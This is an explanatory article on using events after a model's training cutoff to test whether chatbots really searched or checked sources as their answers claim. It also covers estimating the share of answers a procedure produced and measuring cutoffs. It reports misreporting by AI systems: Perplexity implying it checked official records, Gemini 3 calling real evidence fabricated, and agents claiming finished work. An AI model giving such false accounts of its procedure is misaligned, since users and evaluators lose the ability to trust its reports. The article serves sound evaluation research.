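# Using events after a model's training cutoff to test whether it did what it says it did

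## What the test is for

Products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, which are computer programs that generate text. These products often give an account of how they reached an answer, for example by searching the web, comparing a claim with reliable sources and weighing the evidence. The model generates this account the same way it generates the rest of the answer, and nothing guarantees that the account matches what the program did.

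Outsiders can use recent news to check whether a model did what it says it did. A model's training data ends at a cutoff date, so the model cannot remember later events. If it answers questions about those events correctly, and could not have done so by guessing, it probably got the information from outside its training data. If it refers to sources it says it consulted but answers as though the event never happened, there is reason to doubt both the answer and the claim that it consulted them.

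### The Maduro case

On January 3, 2026, US forces seized Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. He went to a jail in New York and pleaded not guilty, as Dirga reported in *Maduro's capture in Venezuela unleashes flood of fake pictures and videos* (2026). Within hours of the seizure, the technology magazine Wired had asked several chatbots about the news. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University reproduced two of the replies in the Columbia Journalism Review article *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026).

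When asked about breaking news involving Maduro, ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Perplexity, which answers questions with the help of web search, said the premise was "not supported by credible reporting or official records." It said Maduro was still president "as of late 2025" and that sensational claims to the contrary probably came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios. The news could be found, since Claude and Google did not make the same mistake, according to the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*.

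Wired attributed the failure to old training data. The version of ChatGPT it used had learned from text up to September 2024, so the denial was "expected behavior." The Tow Center tried the same prompt on January 5, and ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the underlying model over a weekend, so the Tow Center blamed "inconsistent decisions about when to activate Web search tools." It also objected to the word "expected." OpenAI had announced in *Introducing ChatGPT search* that ChatGPT would choose to search depending on the question, so the Tow Center considered it a defect when ChatGPT failed to search on a plain current-events question.

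Two runs of one prompt are weak evidence. By January 5 the web had far more coverage of the raid, and OpenAI may have changed the product by then. But larger trials had similar results. In *Look It Up*, whose latest runs date from August 2026, Kale (2025) gave four models from OpenAI and Anthropic 288 questions whose answers had changed since their training. The models searched on 87.5 to 93.9 percent of them and answered the rest without searching. A question's wording also seems to affect whether a model searches. For *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) wrote 200 questions from news stories of November 17 and 18, 2025. Two of the products they tested, GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast, searched on nearly all the questions that contained a hint of time, such as a year or the word "recent," but on only about four in five of the others.

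Perplexity's reply that official records do not support the claim also implies that the system checked those records, which it may not have done. Jesse Dwyer, a Perplexity spokesperson, told Wired that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud." The Tow Center takes this to mean that the system spent less computing power on the question and may have fallen back on stale data. There are at least three possibilities: the system ran no search; it searched but retrieved only older pages, which would fit the phrase "as of late 2025"; or it found the news and discounted it. The reader sees the same sentence in each case, and AI companies do not disclose exactly how their products decide which questions get a search.

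ChatGPT's users are not much better able to tell whether it searched the web. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* says that answers from a web search "may include citations," so an answer without citations could still have come from a search.

This doesn't mean that chatbots usually respond with denial when people ask about the news. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reported that popular chatbots mostly debunked falsehoods spread by other countries and were better than search engines at not passing them on. That same week, however, several models gave the British fact-checkers at Full Fact (2026) misinformation about false claims then circulating online, both before and after Full Fact had written about those claims. Both tests graded the chatbots' answers, so they don't show how a chatbot reached its verdict.

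### Three things to keep apart

An evaluator has to judge separately whether the answer is right, whether the procedure happened, and whether the procedure produced the answer. A model can find reports of an event and still give the wrong answer about it. The news site Republic World (2026) published its own test on January 5, in which Gemini, Grok and Perplexity confirmed Maduro's capture. ChatGPT drew on news articles and social media posts that reported the capture, but treated them as speculation and rejected the premise.

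| Reply about the capture | Was it right? | Did the product search? | Did the search produce the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, January 3 (Wired) | No | Probably not | Probably no search to credit |
| Perplexity, January 3 (Wired) | No | Unknown | Unknown |
| ChatGPT, January 5 (CJR) | Yes | Yes | Very likely, as the event came after training |
| ChatGPT, by January 5 (Republic World) | No | Apparently | No, the answer went against the reports |

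The last column is the hardest to fill in, and a log of searches is not enough to do it. Kale also gave the four models 783 older questions, once with search switched off and once with search available. GPT-5-mini chose to search on 607 of them and got 464 of those right, but it had already answered 218 of the 464 correctly with search off. So in nearly half of these successes, the model could have given the right answer without searching, and the scores don't show whether it relied on the pages it found or on what it remembered.

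### Training, memory and search

Developers train a language model by having it predict the next word, or part of a word, throughout a very large body of text. After each round of predictions, they adjust the numbers inside the model, called parameters, to make later predictions slightly better. The parameters come to store facts and habits of phrasing that recur in the text. They stop changing when training ends, so later events don't affect them.

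The date after which the training data contains little or nothing is the training cutoff. It is blurrier than it sounds. In Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, the company gives July 2025 as the end of the training data for its model Claude Haiku 4.5. In Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, it gives the same model a "knowledge cutoff" of February 2025, which it defines as the date through which a model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable." (Evaluators can also estimate the date themselves, by testing what the model knows month by month.)

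A post-cutoff event is one whose outcome became known only after the cutoff of the model under test, so the same event can qualify for one model and not another. Maduro's capture is a post-cutoff event for Claude Haiku 4.5 but not for Claude Fable 5.1, whose cutoff is June 2026. Anthropic lists the same cutoff for the four Claude models it now recommends, so the Maduro question can't be used to test whether those models search.

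A model's prior is what it expects before it sees any evidence on a question. A prior need not be mistaken. Maduro was president in September 2024, and foreign troops seldom capture a head of state, so it would be reasonable for a model with no newer information to deny the capture. But a strong prior can persist even after the model sees evidence against it. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy encountered this while testing Google's Gemini 3, whose training data ended in 2024. According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, the model would not accept the date and accused Karpathy of trickery. When he showed it news articles and images from 2025, it dismissed them as fabrications. The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* explains that Karpathy then noticed the search tool was off. With search on, the model accepted the date.

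A plausibility guess is an answer a model picks because it fits the prior, without carrying out the procedure that would establish it. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes a coordinating model that could hand tasks to helpers that searched the web or ran code. Without a reasoning step before it acted, the model often stopped at "a plausible guess from parametric memory" and never verified it. Such a guess is hard to spot because it may well be right.

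Search tools can give a model information from after its training cutoff without changing its parameters. The product sends a query to a search engine and adds text from current web pages to the model's input, alongside the user's question. According to OpenAI's developer guide, the model can choose whether to search based on the prompt. The output available to developers includes an entry for each search, usually with the query. Developers can also restrict the tool to stored copies of pages, so a recorded search may not have retrieved that day's news. In a closed-book run, by contrast, the model answers without search, documents or other tools.

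Old questions can't be used to tell whether a model searched, because it can also answer them correctly from memory. In Kale's figures for the older questions, with search available, GPT-5-mini was right 94 percent of the time when it made no search and 86 percent when it made one. (It presumably searched on the ones it found harder.) On the newer questions it was right 84 percent of the time after one search. Without a search, neither it nor the other three models were ever right, though they skipped the search on only 18 to 36 questions each. Even with so few cases, a right answer to a newer question is strong evidence that the model searched.

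That zero is largely due to how Kale chose the questions. Each asked who held a position, such as head of a company, that had changed hands since training, so a model answering from memory gave the previous holder's name. Pathirage and Srijomkwan took facts from the news and offered four possible answers plus the option to abstain. Without search, the five products they tested often abstained. When the products did answer, they were right 69 to 79 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. A new question distinguishes search from memory only if a plausible guess would be wrong. One question in this test asked which precious metal had fallen by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in New Delhi, and a reader who knows roughly what gold and silver cost can work that out without having seen the market report.

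### False reports, mistakes and lies

A claimed procedure is an action or line of reasoning that a model says it carried out to reach its answer. "Maduro has not been captured" is a factual error about Venezuela and claims no procedure. "I checked the official records" does claim one, and the claim is false if the model did not check them. A model can make either error without the other, since it may invent a search and still answer correctly, or report a real search and still get the answer wrong.

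Perplexity's sentence falls between the two. Read strictly, it is about what the records support, but most readers will take it to mean that someone has checked them. An evaluator therefore has to decide before the test which wordings count as a claim to have checked, or ask the model directly what it did.

A false statement is a lie only if the speaker knows it is false and wants the listener to believe it. People dispute whether language models can know or want anything in this sense, and the text of a reply seldom settles the question. Perplexity's reply could have a simpler explanation. Articles that debunk rumors often mention credible reporting and official records, and a model trained on them could reproduce such phrases along with the denial, without intending to deceive anyone. This is a guess, and nobody outside the company can confirm it. The test works without knowing the cause,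 because it only compares what the model claims to have done with what happened. A false "I searched" misleads the user whatever caused it, and so does an AI agent's report that it finished work it never finished.

The test also does not assume that a model should search. A model passes if it answers from memory and says so. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) documents the fault of searching when no search could help. Access to search made models more accurate on questions that had answers, but worse at declining questions that had none.

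### Which claims to test

This test suits four kinds of claim. The simplest is that the model ran a search, since a search either happened or did not, and there is often a record of it.

A model's claim to have checked a statement is true only if the model found relevant sources and compared the statement with them. Perplexity's reply implied this kind of check, so a search alone would not have made the reply true.

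Models also claim to have set knowledge aside. A researcher might ask a model trained through mid-2026 to forecast Venezuelan politics as of December 2025, ignoring everything after that date, and the model may well reply that it has done so. The researcher can check this by comparing its forecasts of events it has read about with its forecasts of post-cutoff events, which it has no knowledge of to ignore. If the first set is far better, the model probably used what it was told to ignore, though events soon after December 2025 are also easier to forecast for legitimate reasons.

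Finally, the test can check a model's stated reasoning. A model may list evidence as the basis for a conclusion it had already reached. If the event is in its training data, it can recall the outcome and then find reasons that fit. Using an event after the cutoff rules out that recall, and an evaluator can then change the evidence the model is given and see whether its answer changes.

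## What a right or wrong answer can show

Perplexity could have denied Maduro's capture with or without running a search, so a denial doesn't show whether it ran one. The same doubt applies to any answer when the evaluator has no record of how the model produced it.

### Five histories behind an answer

The table lists five ways a model can produce a reply about an event after its training cutoff. The example is a search, but a fact check or a calculation would work the same way.

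| What the model did | Likely reply | Would "I searched" be true? |
|---|---|---|
| Searched and used what it found | Right, unless the source was wrong or the model misread it | Yes |
| Searched, but kept to its prior | Wrong, and typically out of date | Yes |
| Searched and found nothing that settled the question | An abstention, or a guess that is usually wrong | Yes |
| Did not search, and guessed | Usually wrong | No |
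| Did not search, and said so | An abstention, or an answer labeled as coming from memory | No, but the model makes no such claim |

In Republic World's test, ChatGPT stuck to its prior belief and dismissed reports of Maduro's capture as speculation. Such cases are easier to establish in mathematics, where nobody disputes the right answer. *When to Trust Tools?* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studied models that write and run short programs while working on math problems. One problem asks for the square of the smallest distance between the origin and the curve y = ½x² − 9. The program returned 17, which is correct, but the model answered 18 because its own reasoning had led to that number. Cases like this made up at least 15 percent of the errors for every combination of model and test. The models were small by current standards, so the rate may not apply to today's products.

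A model can also carry out a procedure, learn nothing from it and go ahead anyway. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) describes an experiment with agents, which are models that use tools to do tasks. When the researchers made one decisive record unavailable, the agents acted less often, but they still acted in 46.5 to 53.5 percent of the episodes they completed. In 65 of the 66 episodes where an agent acted, it had called the tool that should have supplied the record, though it may have acted before noticing that the record was missing.

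A model can get a question wrong even when it has been given a passage that supports the right answer. For *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) asked six models about post-cutoff events and gave them a short passage with each question. When the passage supported the correct answer, the models were right 71.6 to 86.9 percent of the time. When it supported a false answer, they adopted that answer 71.6 to 94.1 percent of the time. A wrong answer can therefore be evidence that the model carried out the procedure, because a model that repeats an error planted in a passage has almost certainly used the passage.

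Tools can also lead a model to wrong answers on questions it would otherwise get right. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026), several models adopted corrupted tool results on 49.1 to 60.2 percent of the questions they had answered correctly without a tool. An evaluator who saw only the wrong answers might well conclude that these models had ignored their tools.

### What a right answer leaves open

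If a guess would rarely be right, a right answer to a post-cutoff question shows that the model had information about the event. The model may have searched for it, the user's wording may have revealed the answer, or the training data may have run later than the developer said.

A model can answer some questions about recent events without recent information. Lai and Huang asked OpenAI's o4-mini when Microsoft ended support for Windows 10. They give the model's cutoff as June 2024, but it correctly answered October 14, 2025, without being given a passage. Microsoft had announced the date well in advance.

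A log of the model's steps narrows down the ways it could have reached its answer but doesn't settle which one it used. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, gave AI agents multiple-choice questions about gene activity in individual cells, along with the data needed to answer them. In one run, the researchers had deleted the correct answer, the gene PECAM1, from the data. The agent noted that PECAM1 was missing, chose it anyway as "the only option left," and got full marks.

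Zhang and Li also prove that no method of scoring a single run can rule this out. For any run, it is possible to construct two agents that take the same steps and give the same answer, but if the data changed, one would follow the new data and the other would repeat its old answer. A grader who sees only the original run cannot tell the two apart and must give them the same score.

Zhang and Li changed the data and ran the agents again. They removed the evidence for the correct answer in some versions and made it point to a different answer in others. On 18 questions, agents built on Claude were right 95 percent of the time with the original data and 83 percent with no data. In just 41 percent of cases, the agent was right on the original data, changed or qualified its answer when the evidence was removed, and switched answers when the evidence was reversed. Most of the agents that stuck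 to their answers never mentioned a conflict with known biology, which might have been a reasonable ground for distrusting the data.

For ten of the questions, Zhang and Li then replaced the gene names with meaningless codes. Accuracy without data fell from 87 to 27 percent, close to chance, while accuracy with data barely changed. The agents followed reversed evidence in 93 percent of runs, up from 58 percent. Using post-cutoff events has a similar effect on questions about the news, because the model can still find the evidence but lacks most of what it could have used instead.

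### Estimating how many answers came from the procedure

With a batch of questions, an evaluator can estimate how often the procedure produced the answer. This takes three kinds of run. In free runs the model decides for itself whether to search, as it would for an ordinary user, and the share it gets right is the observed accuracy, A. In enforced runs the evaluator makes it search every time, and the share it gets right is r. Closed-book runs give the guess rate, g. If π is the share of free-run answers that came from the procedure, then

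A = πr + (1 − π)g

Here πr is the share of right answers that came from searching and (1 − π)g the share that came from guessing. Solving for π gives

π = (A − g)/(r − g)

Since r already allows for searches that fail, π covers failed searches as well as successful ones.

Epidemiologists use the same formula, which they call the Rogan-Gladen estimator after a 1978 paper, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Some sick people test negative and some healthy people test positive, much as some searches fail and some guesses succeed. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3 percent, tested positive for HIV. The corrected estimate is 2.4 percent, because the rapid test is also positive for about 3 percent of people without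 the virus.

In an invented example, a language model answers 60 questions about post-cutoff events in free runs and gets 20 right, so A is about 0.33. Enforced runs give r = 0.55 and closed-book runs give g = 0.02. Then π = (0.333 − 0.02)/(0.55 − 0.02), or about 0.59, which means roughly 35 of the 60 answers came from a search.

With only 60 questions, luck can affect the estimate a lot. The standard error of A is the square root of A(1 − A)/60, or about 0.061. Dividing by r − g gives the standard error of π, about 0.115, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95 percent margin of about ±0.23. The true share could plausibly be anywhere from 0.37 to 0.82. If the model said it had searched for all 60 answers, and its free searches work as well as its enforced ones, some of those claims are probably false.

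That margin assumes r and g are known exactly. If the evaluator had estimated each from a separate set of 60 questions, the margin would grow to about ±0.27. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval for this situation. The interval was developed for language models that grade other models' answers, where the grader's two error rates also have to be estimated from a sample.

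Suppose instead that the questions are about older events, and the model can answer 44.5 percent of them from memory. (*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that one model reached that figure on an older set of web-research questions, though with four tries at each.) If r stays at 0.55 and π at 0.59, A rises to about 0.51, but the estimate of π becomes less precise because r − g shrinks from 0.53 to 0.105. Dividing by such a small number magnifies chance error in A nearly tenfold, and the margin on π becomes about ±1.2. That covers every possible value of π, from 0 to 1, so the result is uninformative. Getting back to ±0.23 would take about 1,700 questions. This loss of precision is the main reason to use post-cutoff events.

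### How much one answer is worth

In the post-cutoff example, a right answer is 27.5 times as likely after a search as after a guess (0.55 against 0.02). A wrong answer is only about twice as likely after a guess as after a search (0.98 against 0.45). An evaluator who started at even odds that the model had searched should be about 96 percent sure that it had after a right answer, and should still put the chance at 31 percent after a wrong one.

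*A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the general formulas for medical tests, which take account of how common the condition is instead of assuming even odds. With π at 0.59, about 16 of the 40 wrong answers in the example would have come from a search, so an evaluator who took every wrong answer as proof of a skipped search would be wrong about those 16. Of the 20 right answers, on average fewer than one would be a lucky guess. On the older questions, about 11 of the 30 right answers would have come without a search.

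These odds compare only searching and guessing. If the answers reached the free runs another way, such as through a news summary that the product adds to every conversation, but did not reach the closed-book runs, the formula would count those answers as searches.

### Where the formula can mislead

The formula assumes that the questions a model chooses to search on are no easier or harder than the rest, which may not be true. In Kale's test, GPT-5-mini seemed to search on the older questions it found harder.

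For example, suppose 30 of the 60 invented questions are easy, with enforced searches succeeding 80 percent of the time, and the other 30 are hard, with enforced searches succeeding 30 percent of the time. The overall r is still 0.55. A model that searches on all the easy questions and none of the hard ones has a true π of 0.5, but the formula gives 0.74. If it searches only on the hard ones, the formula gives 0.26. An evaluator can correct for this by calculating π separately for each group, as Edwards and colleagues recommend when a medical test's accuracy varies between groups of patients. This works only for differences the evaluator can see in advance, such as the topic or how widely the press covered the event.

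Enforced runs may also differ from free ones because evaluators usually enforce a search with an instruction, which can change how a model treats what it finds. In one prompt, Lai and Huang told models to check whether the passage was reliable and to base their answer mainly on it. When the passages supported the correct answer, this prompt lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy on post-cutoff questions from 86.9 to 78.0 percent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 71.6 to 56.0 percent, largely because the models abstained more.

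If the right value of r for the free runs in the invented example were 0.50 instead of 0.55, the estimate of π would move from 0.59 to 0.65, a tolerable change. On the older questions, where g is 0.445, the same correction would push π to 1.13, which is impossible. An estimate below 0 or above 1 can happen by chance, but it can also mean that r or g doesn't fit the free runs. Lee and colleagues cut their intervals off at 0 and 1, which is sensible for a published figure, but the evaluator should look at the uncut number first.

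Borrowing r or g from another model is risky for the same reason. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) examined the practice of measuring a grading model's error rates on one model's answers and reusing them for another's. In a biology test, the graders were much better at telling right from wrong in one model's answers than in the other's, so reusing the error rates could make the better model look worse, with high apparent confidence. Fiedler shows that the resulting bias grows as the equivalent of r − g shrinks.

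Finally, the formula treats every answer as coming either from the procedure or from a guess, when a single answer may draw on both. Psychologists have long had this problem with human memory. People may recognize a word because they recall seeing it or because it merely feels familiar, and both can contribute to one response. Larry Jacoby tried to separate the two by comparing a task in which they lead to the same response with one in which they lead to different responses, as Balota (2026) recounts in *Attention, memory and consciousness*. Jacoby assumed that recollection and familiarity work independently, so that the chance of at least one succeeding is R + F − RF, where R is the chance of recollection and F the chance of familiarity. Critics disputed that assumption. The method also requires each process to work the same way in both tasks, which is another strong assumption.

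The same sum roughly shows how much mixing matters for language models. Suppose an enforced run succeeds whenever either the search or the model's memory supplies the answer, and the two are independent. With r = 0.55 and g = 0.02, the search alone would succeed on 54 percent of questions, so memory adds almost nothing. With the same r and g = 0.445, the search alone would succeed on only 19 percent. Independence is doubtful here too, because a model that knows a subject well will probably write better queries, even about events after its cutoff.

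### Abstentions and yes/no questions

The guess rate depends on how the evaluator scores questions the model declines to answer. The 69 to 79 percent accuracy that Pathirage and Srijomkwan found without search covers only the questions the products answered. The products correctly answered 19 to 39 percent of all the questions drawn from recent news. Evaluators can reasonably exclude unanswered questions or count them as wrong, but they must use the same rule for A, r and g.

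The simpler choice is to count an abstention as not right and report the number of abstentions separately. Lai and Huang do this by labeling each response as correct, the planted false answer, an abstention or any other error. If the evaluator leaves abstentions out, π describes only the questions the model answered, which are probably the ones where it had some clue about the answer.

The guess rate, g, also depends on the prompt. Lai and Huang told the models to abstain in closed-book runs if they didn't know, and g was between 1.3 and 10.0 percent on post-cutoff events. A model without that instruction may guess more. Suppose a model abstains on 40 of 60 four-option questions in closed-book runs and gets 15 of the other 20 right. Its guess rate is 0.25. If the prompt in the free runs makes it guess at random on those 40, it will get about 10 more right, for a guess rate of 0.42. An evaluator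 who used 0.25 in the formula would count the extra lucky guesses as searches and overestimate π.

An abstention shouldn't count as evidence of a false claim, because a model that abstains may truthfully report either that it never searched or that it searched and found nothing. The claim "I searched and found nothing" needs to be checked against the trace, the recorded sequence of tool calls and results.

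Yes/no questions have a high guess rate because random answers are right half the time. A model can do better by relying on its prior. Dramatic claims about the news are usually false, so a model that always answers no will often be right without checking anything.

Such questions can still be useful if the model nearly always succeeds when it searches. With r = 0.95, g = 0.5 and the same π as before, 60 questions give a margin of about ±0.24, almost as good as in the first example. But a right answer is only 1.9 times as likely after a search as after a guess, while a wrong answer is ten times as likely after a guess as after a search, so a wrong answer is stronger evidence of guessing than a right answer is of searching. These results depend on keeping g near 0.5, which evaluators can do by using equal numbers of true and false claims.

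## Finding where a model's knowledge ends

A low guess rate depends on asking about events the model has never read about. Evaluators often choose those events using the developer's stated cutoff, but the model's knowledge may end before or after that date.

In *FinCutBench* (2026), Li, Wan and colleagues tested ten models on financial facts, with 200 multiple-choice questions for each month, and looked for the month in which accuracy reached its lowest level. OpenAI gives February 16, 2026, as the cutoff of GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model's accuracy kept falling until June. When the researchers repeated the analysis on random resamples of the questions, the lowest point was between March and June in most of them. In *HindsightBench* (2026), Jia found errors in the other direction. Some models' knowledge ended as much as eight months before the stated date. A stated date that is too early harms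 this test more, because questions about supposedly new events would then measure memory.

A single cutoff date also covers several stages of training. After the main stage, developers train a model on smaller sets of data, such as example conversations, that shape how it answers, and these later stages can add newer facts. OpenAI gives April 30, 2026, as the cutoff of GPT-6 Astra, but Li and colleagues point out that, according to the company's disclosures, some training data may have been collected as late as August 6.

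A model's knowledge also tends to fade gradually. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy began to fall after November 2025 and took seven months to reach its lowest level. The end point can vary by subject too. Claude Haiku 5.5's knowledge ended in March 2026 for market-wide price movements and in June for industry news.

### Old text in new data

A model's knowledge can lag behind its stated cutoff because recent collections of web pages contain a lot of old text. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "effective cutoff" for the date that best matches what a model knows from a particular source. A model can have different effective cutoffs for Wikipedia and for newspapers.

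They estimated it using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. Perplexity is low when the text closely resembles something in the training data. They collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023, and looked for the month whose versions a model predicted best. The developers of RedPajama, a family of openly documented models, had included a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia in the training data, but the RedPajama model predicted versions from mid-2019 best.

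RedPajama's training data is public, so Cheng and colleagues could look for the cause. More than 80 percent of the Wikipedia articles in it were versions from before 2023. Many came from Common Crawl, a public web archive whose new editions include plenty of old pages. Developers try to remove duplicates, but their software misses many. In another dataset, the researchers found two copies of the article on the Qing dynasty that differed only in the numbering of the references.

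This method requires the probabilities a model assigns to each word, which companies often keep private. It also finds the version of a text that the model predicts best, which may not be the latest one in its training data. An evaluator who took mid-2019 as the RedPajama model's cutoff would end up asking it about events covered in the 2023 copy of Wikipedia it was trained on.

### Finding the drop with news questions

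Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, used a method that needs only a model's answers. They sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and grouped each day's items by topic. The language model DeepSeek-V3 then turned the stories into 8,415 candidate questions. The researchers reviewed these by hand and kept the 1,713 whose answers they considered unpredictable before the news broke, about seven a week. A suitable question asked who had been shot outside a New York hotel on a certain morning. They rejected one that asked for the date of Cinco de Mayo.

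Each model answered all the questions without search. DeepSeek-V3 scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it matched the reference answer, and its scores agreed closely with those of two human graders on a sample of 500 questions.

The researchers then put the scores in date order and used the PELT (Pruned Exact Linear Time) algorithm to find changepoints, the dates when the average score shifts. PELT divides the timeline into stretches and measures how far the scores in each stretch lie from that stretch's average. Adding a break never worsens the fit, so the algorithm adds a penalty for each break and keeps only breaks that improve the fit by more than the penalty. It saves time by discarding break dates that cannot be part of the best solution.

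Suppose a model's average scores over ten weeks are 1.6, 1.7, 1.6, 1.7, 1.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2. With no break, the average is 0.9 and the squared distances from it add up to 5.5. A break after the fifth week cuts the total to 0.024. If each break adds a penalty of 1, that break is worth making, but a second one could reduce the total by at most 0.024 and would add another 1.

The table compares the changepoints with the cutoff each developer states and the cutoff each model gives when asked. All the dates come from Pęzik and colleagues.

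| Model | Developer's date | Model's own answer | Drops found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 |

xAI's Grok-4 has the clearest pattern. Its scores averaged about 1.7 until the month of its stated cutoff, then fell in two steps six weeks apart.

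Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterward. The researchers suggest that Anthropic first trained it on data ending in early 2023 and later added a more limited selection of newer material. That may be right, but they also found a first drop in February 2023 for 12 models from nine companies, and it is unlikely that all nine finished a stage of training in the same month. The questions may have become harder around then, or the companies may have used similar web data with thinner coverage of later news.

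One way to check whether the later questions are harder is to give all the questions to models too old to know any of the answers. Li and colleagues did this with four Qwen2.5 models released before the test period. Between the first four months and the last four, the old models' accuracy fell by 3.9 percentage points and GPT-6 Astra's by 50.2, so changes in difficulty explain little of Astra's decline.

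The score of GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, fell from an average of 0.72 to 0.19 for September 2023. Pęzik and colleagues conclude that the model's reliable knowledge ends that month, ten months before the cutoff they attribute to OpenAI. *Re-Search* (2026), however, lists the cutoff as June 2024. But a few correct answers about later events could reflect real knowledge of early 2024, so starting a post-cutoff test in September 2023 would be risky.

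### Refusing to answer and not knowing

A model may decline to answer a question it would have got right. When Li and colleagues let GPT-6 Astra answer "I don't know," it did so on 96.4 percent of questions about January to September 2026 and answered only 3.5 percent correctly. When it had to choose one of four options, it was right 53.8 percent of the time. If it guessed at random whenever it couldn't answer, it could answer about 38 percent of the questions. An evaluator who had used only the first prompt would have concluded that the model had learned almost nothing about 2026.

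LLMLagBench has the same weakness, since its prompt tells models not to speculate and to admit when they don't know. Pęzik and colleagues therefore count refusals separately. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 46.8 percent of questions in its middle period and 95.1 percent after December 2024. The last drop in its scores could reflect missing data, a habit of declining questions about recent dates, or both. The scores don't show which, so a cutoff measured this way may be too early.

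A model can also know a new fact but give the old one by default. *ViAdminShift* (2026) describes this behavior in answers to questions about Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform. Most models that knew about the change would have looked out of date on questions that didn't name the reform, but they gave the newer answer when it was named. Evaluators should name an event or give its date when they check whether a model knows about it.

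### Asking the model

Models are unreliable sources for their own cutoffs. All four models in the table gave dates earlier than their developers did, and GPT-OSS-120B's was almost three years too early. Its answer, September 2021, is the cutoff OpenAI stated for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, and many web pages about ChatGPT repeat that date. GPT-OSS-120B may have learned the date from those pages, which would make its answer a guess based on what sounds plausible.

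Asking a model whether it knows individual facts doesn't help much. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on dated US economic figures, stock prices and interest rate decisions. GPT-5 chose the right answer 76 percent of the time but claimed to know only 38 percent of the facts. On the facts it said it didn't know, it was still right 61 percent of the time, compared with about 27 percent by chance.

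Meta's Llama-3.3-70B made the opposite mistake. Its accuracy fell to about chance for dates after mid-2021, but it still claimed to know such facts for dates up to early 2023. LLMLagBench found later drops in this model's accuracy, in February and September 2023, probably because a headline is much easier to recall than a month-end share price. Evaluators should therefore measure the cutoff with questions like those they plan to use.

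### Models trained only on old text

Some researchers set the cutoff themselves by training a model only on text from before a chosen date. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) built TypewriterLM from books, parliamentary debates, court records and other English texts published between 1700 and 1913. They removed web addresses and modern library stamps from the scans. They also made the example answers they trained it on almost entirely from words in the old sources, because conversations written by a current model would have brought in modern knowledge.

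They then tested the model for leaks. They measured how well it predicted descriptions of 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines, which run from 1700 to 2025. Its predictions got worse around 1913, as they should have. They also asked it directly about 1,168 events from after the cutoff. The version that leaked most gave the correct year and some further detail for about one of them (0.1 percent). The figure was 0.6 percent under a looser standard that did not require the year.

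These rates are low partly because the model is weak. The same version met the strict standard on 6.2 percent of the events before its cutoff, so its training data could have covered many later events that it couldn't recall. Qian and colleagues had this problem with even smaller models trained on data up to fixed dates, which scored close to chance on events both before and after their cutoffs.

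Luo and colleagues traced two leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to periodicals. The catalog listed every volume under the year the series began, so later volumes got through the filter. Talkie-1930, a larger model with a cutoff of 1930, can name who was US president in 1936. If leaks occur even when researchers choose every source, evaluators should expect them in models trained on the open web.

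### Choosing a start date and checking each question

An evaluator should start from the latest date the model's knowledge could plausibly reach. For GPT-6 Astra, the safest choice is August 6, 2026, the latest possible date for some of its data according to OpenAI's disclosures, rather than the stated cutoff of April 30 or the measured cutoff in June. For Claude Haiku 4.5, it would be July 2025, when its training data ends, although Li and colleagues measured a drop in February.

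If the developer gives no cutoff date, as with the Qwen models that Li and colleagues tested, the release date can serve instead. It is a firm limit for a downloadable model, because the downloaded copy doesn't change. A company can update a model on its own servers without changing its name, so the date of the test also matters for those models.

*Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) applies a similar rule to training examples for a detector of outdated facts. It treats the cutoff as a range and keeps an example only if its label would be the same for every date in the range. Even with a range of 12 months either way, 70.9 percent of the examples remained. A post-cutoff test would similarly use only events that happened after the latest plausible cutoff.

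It is wise to leave a further gap after the latest date. There is no standard length, but two months seems reasonable when the date comes from a specific disclosure, and more when it comes only from measured accuracy. For GPT-6 Astra, a two-month gap means using events from early October 2026 onward. A longer gap means fewer events qualify. A gap also won't suit a study that compares results just before and just after the cutoff, because that study needs a more exact date.

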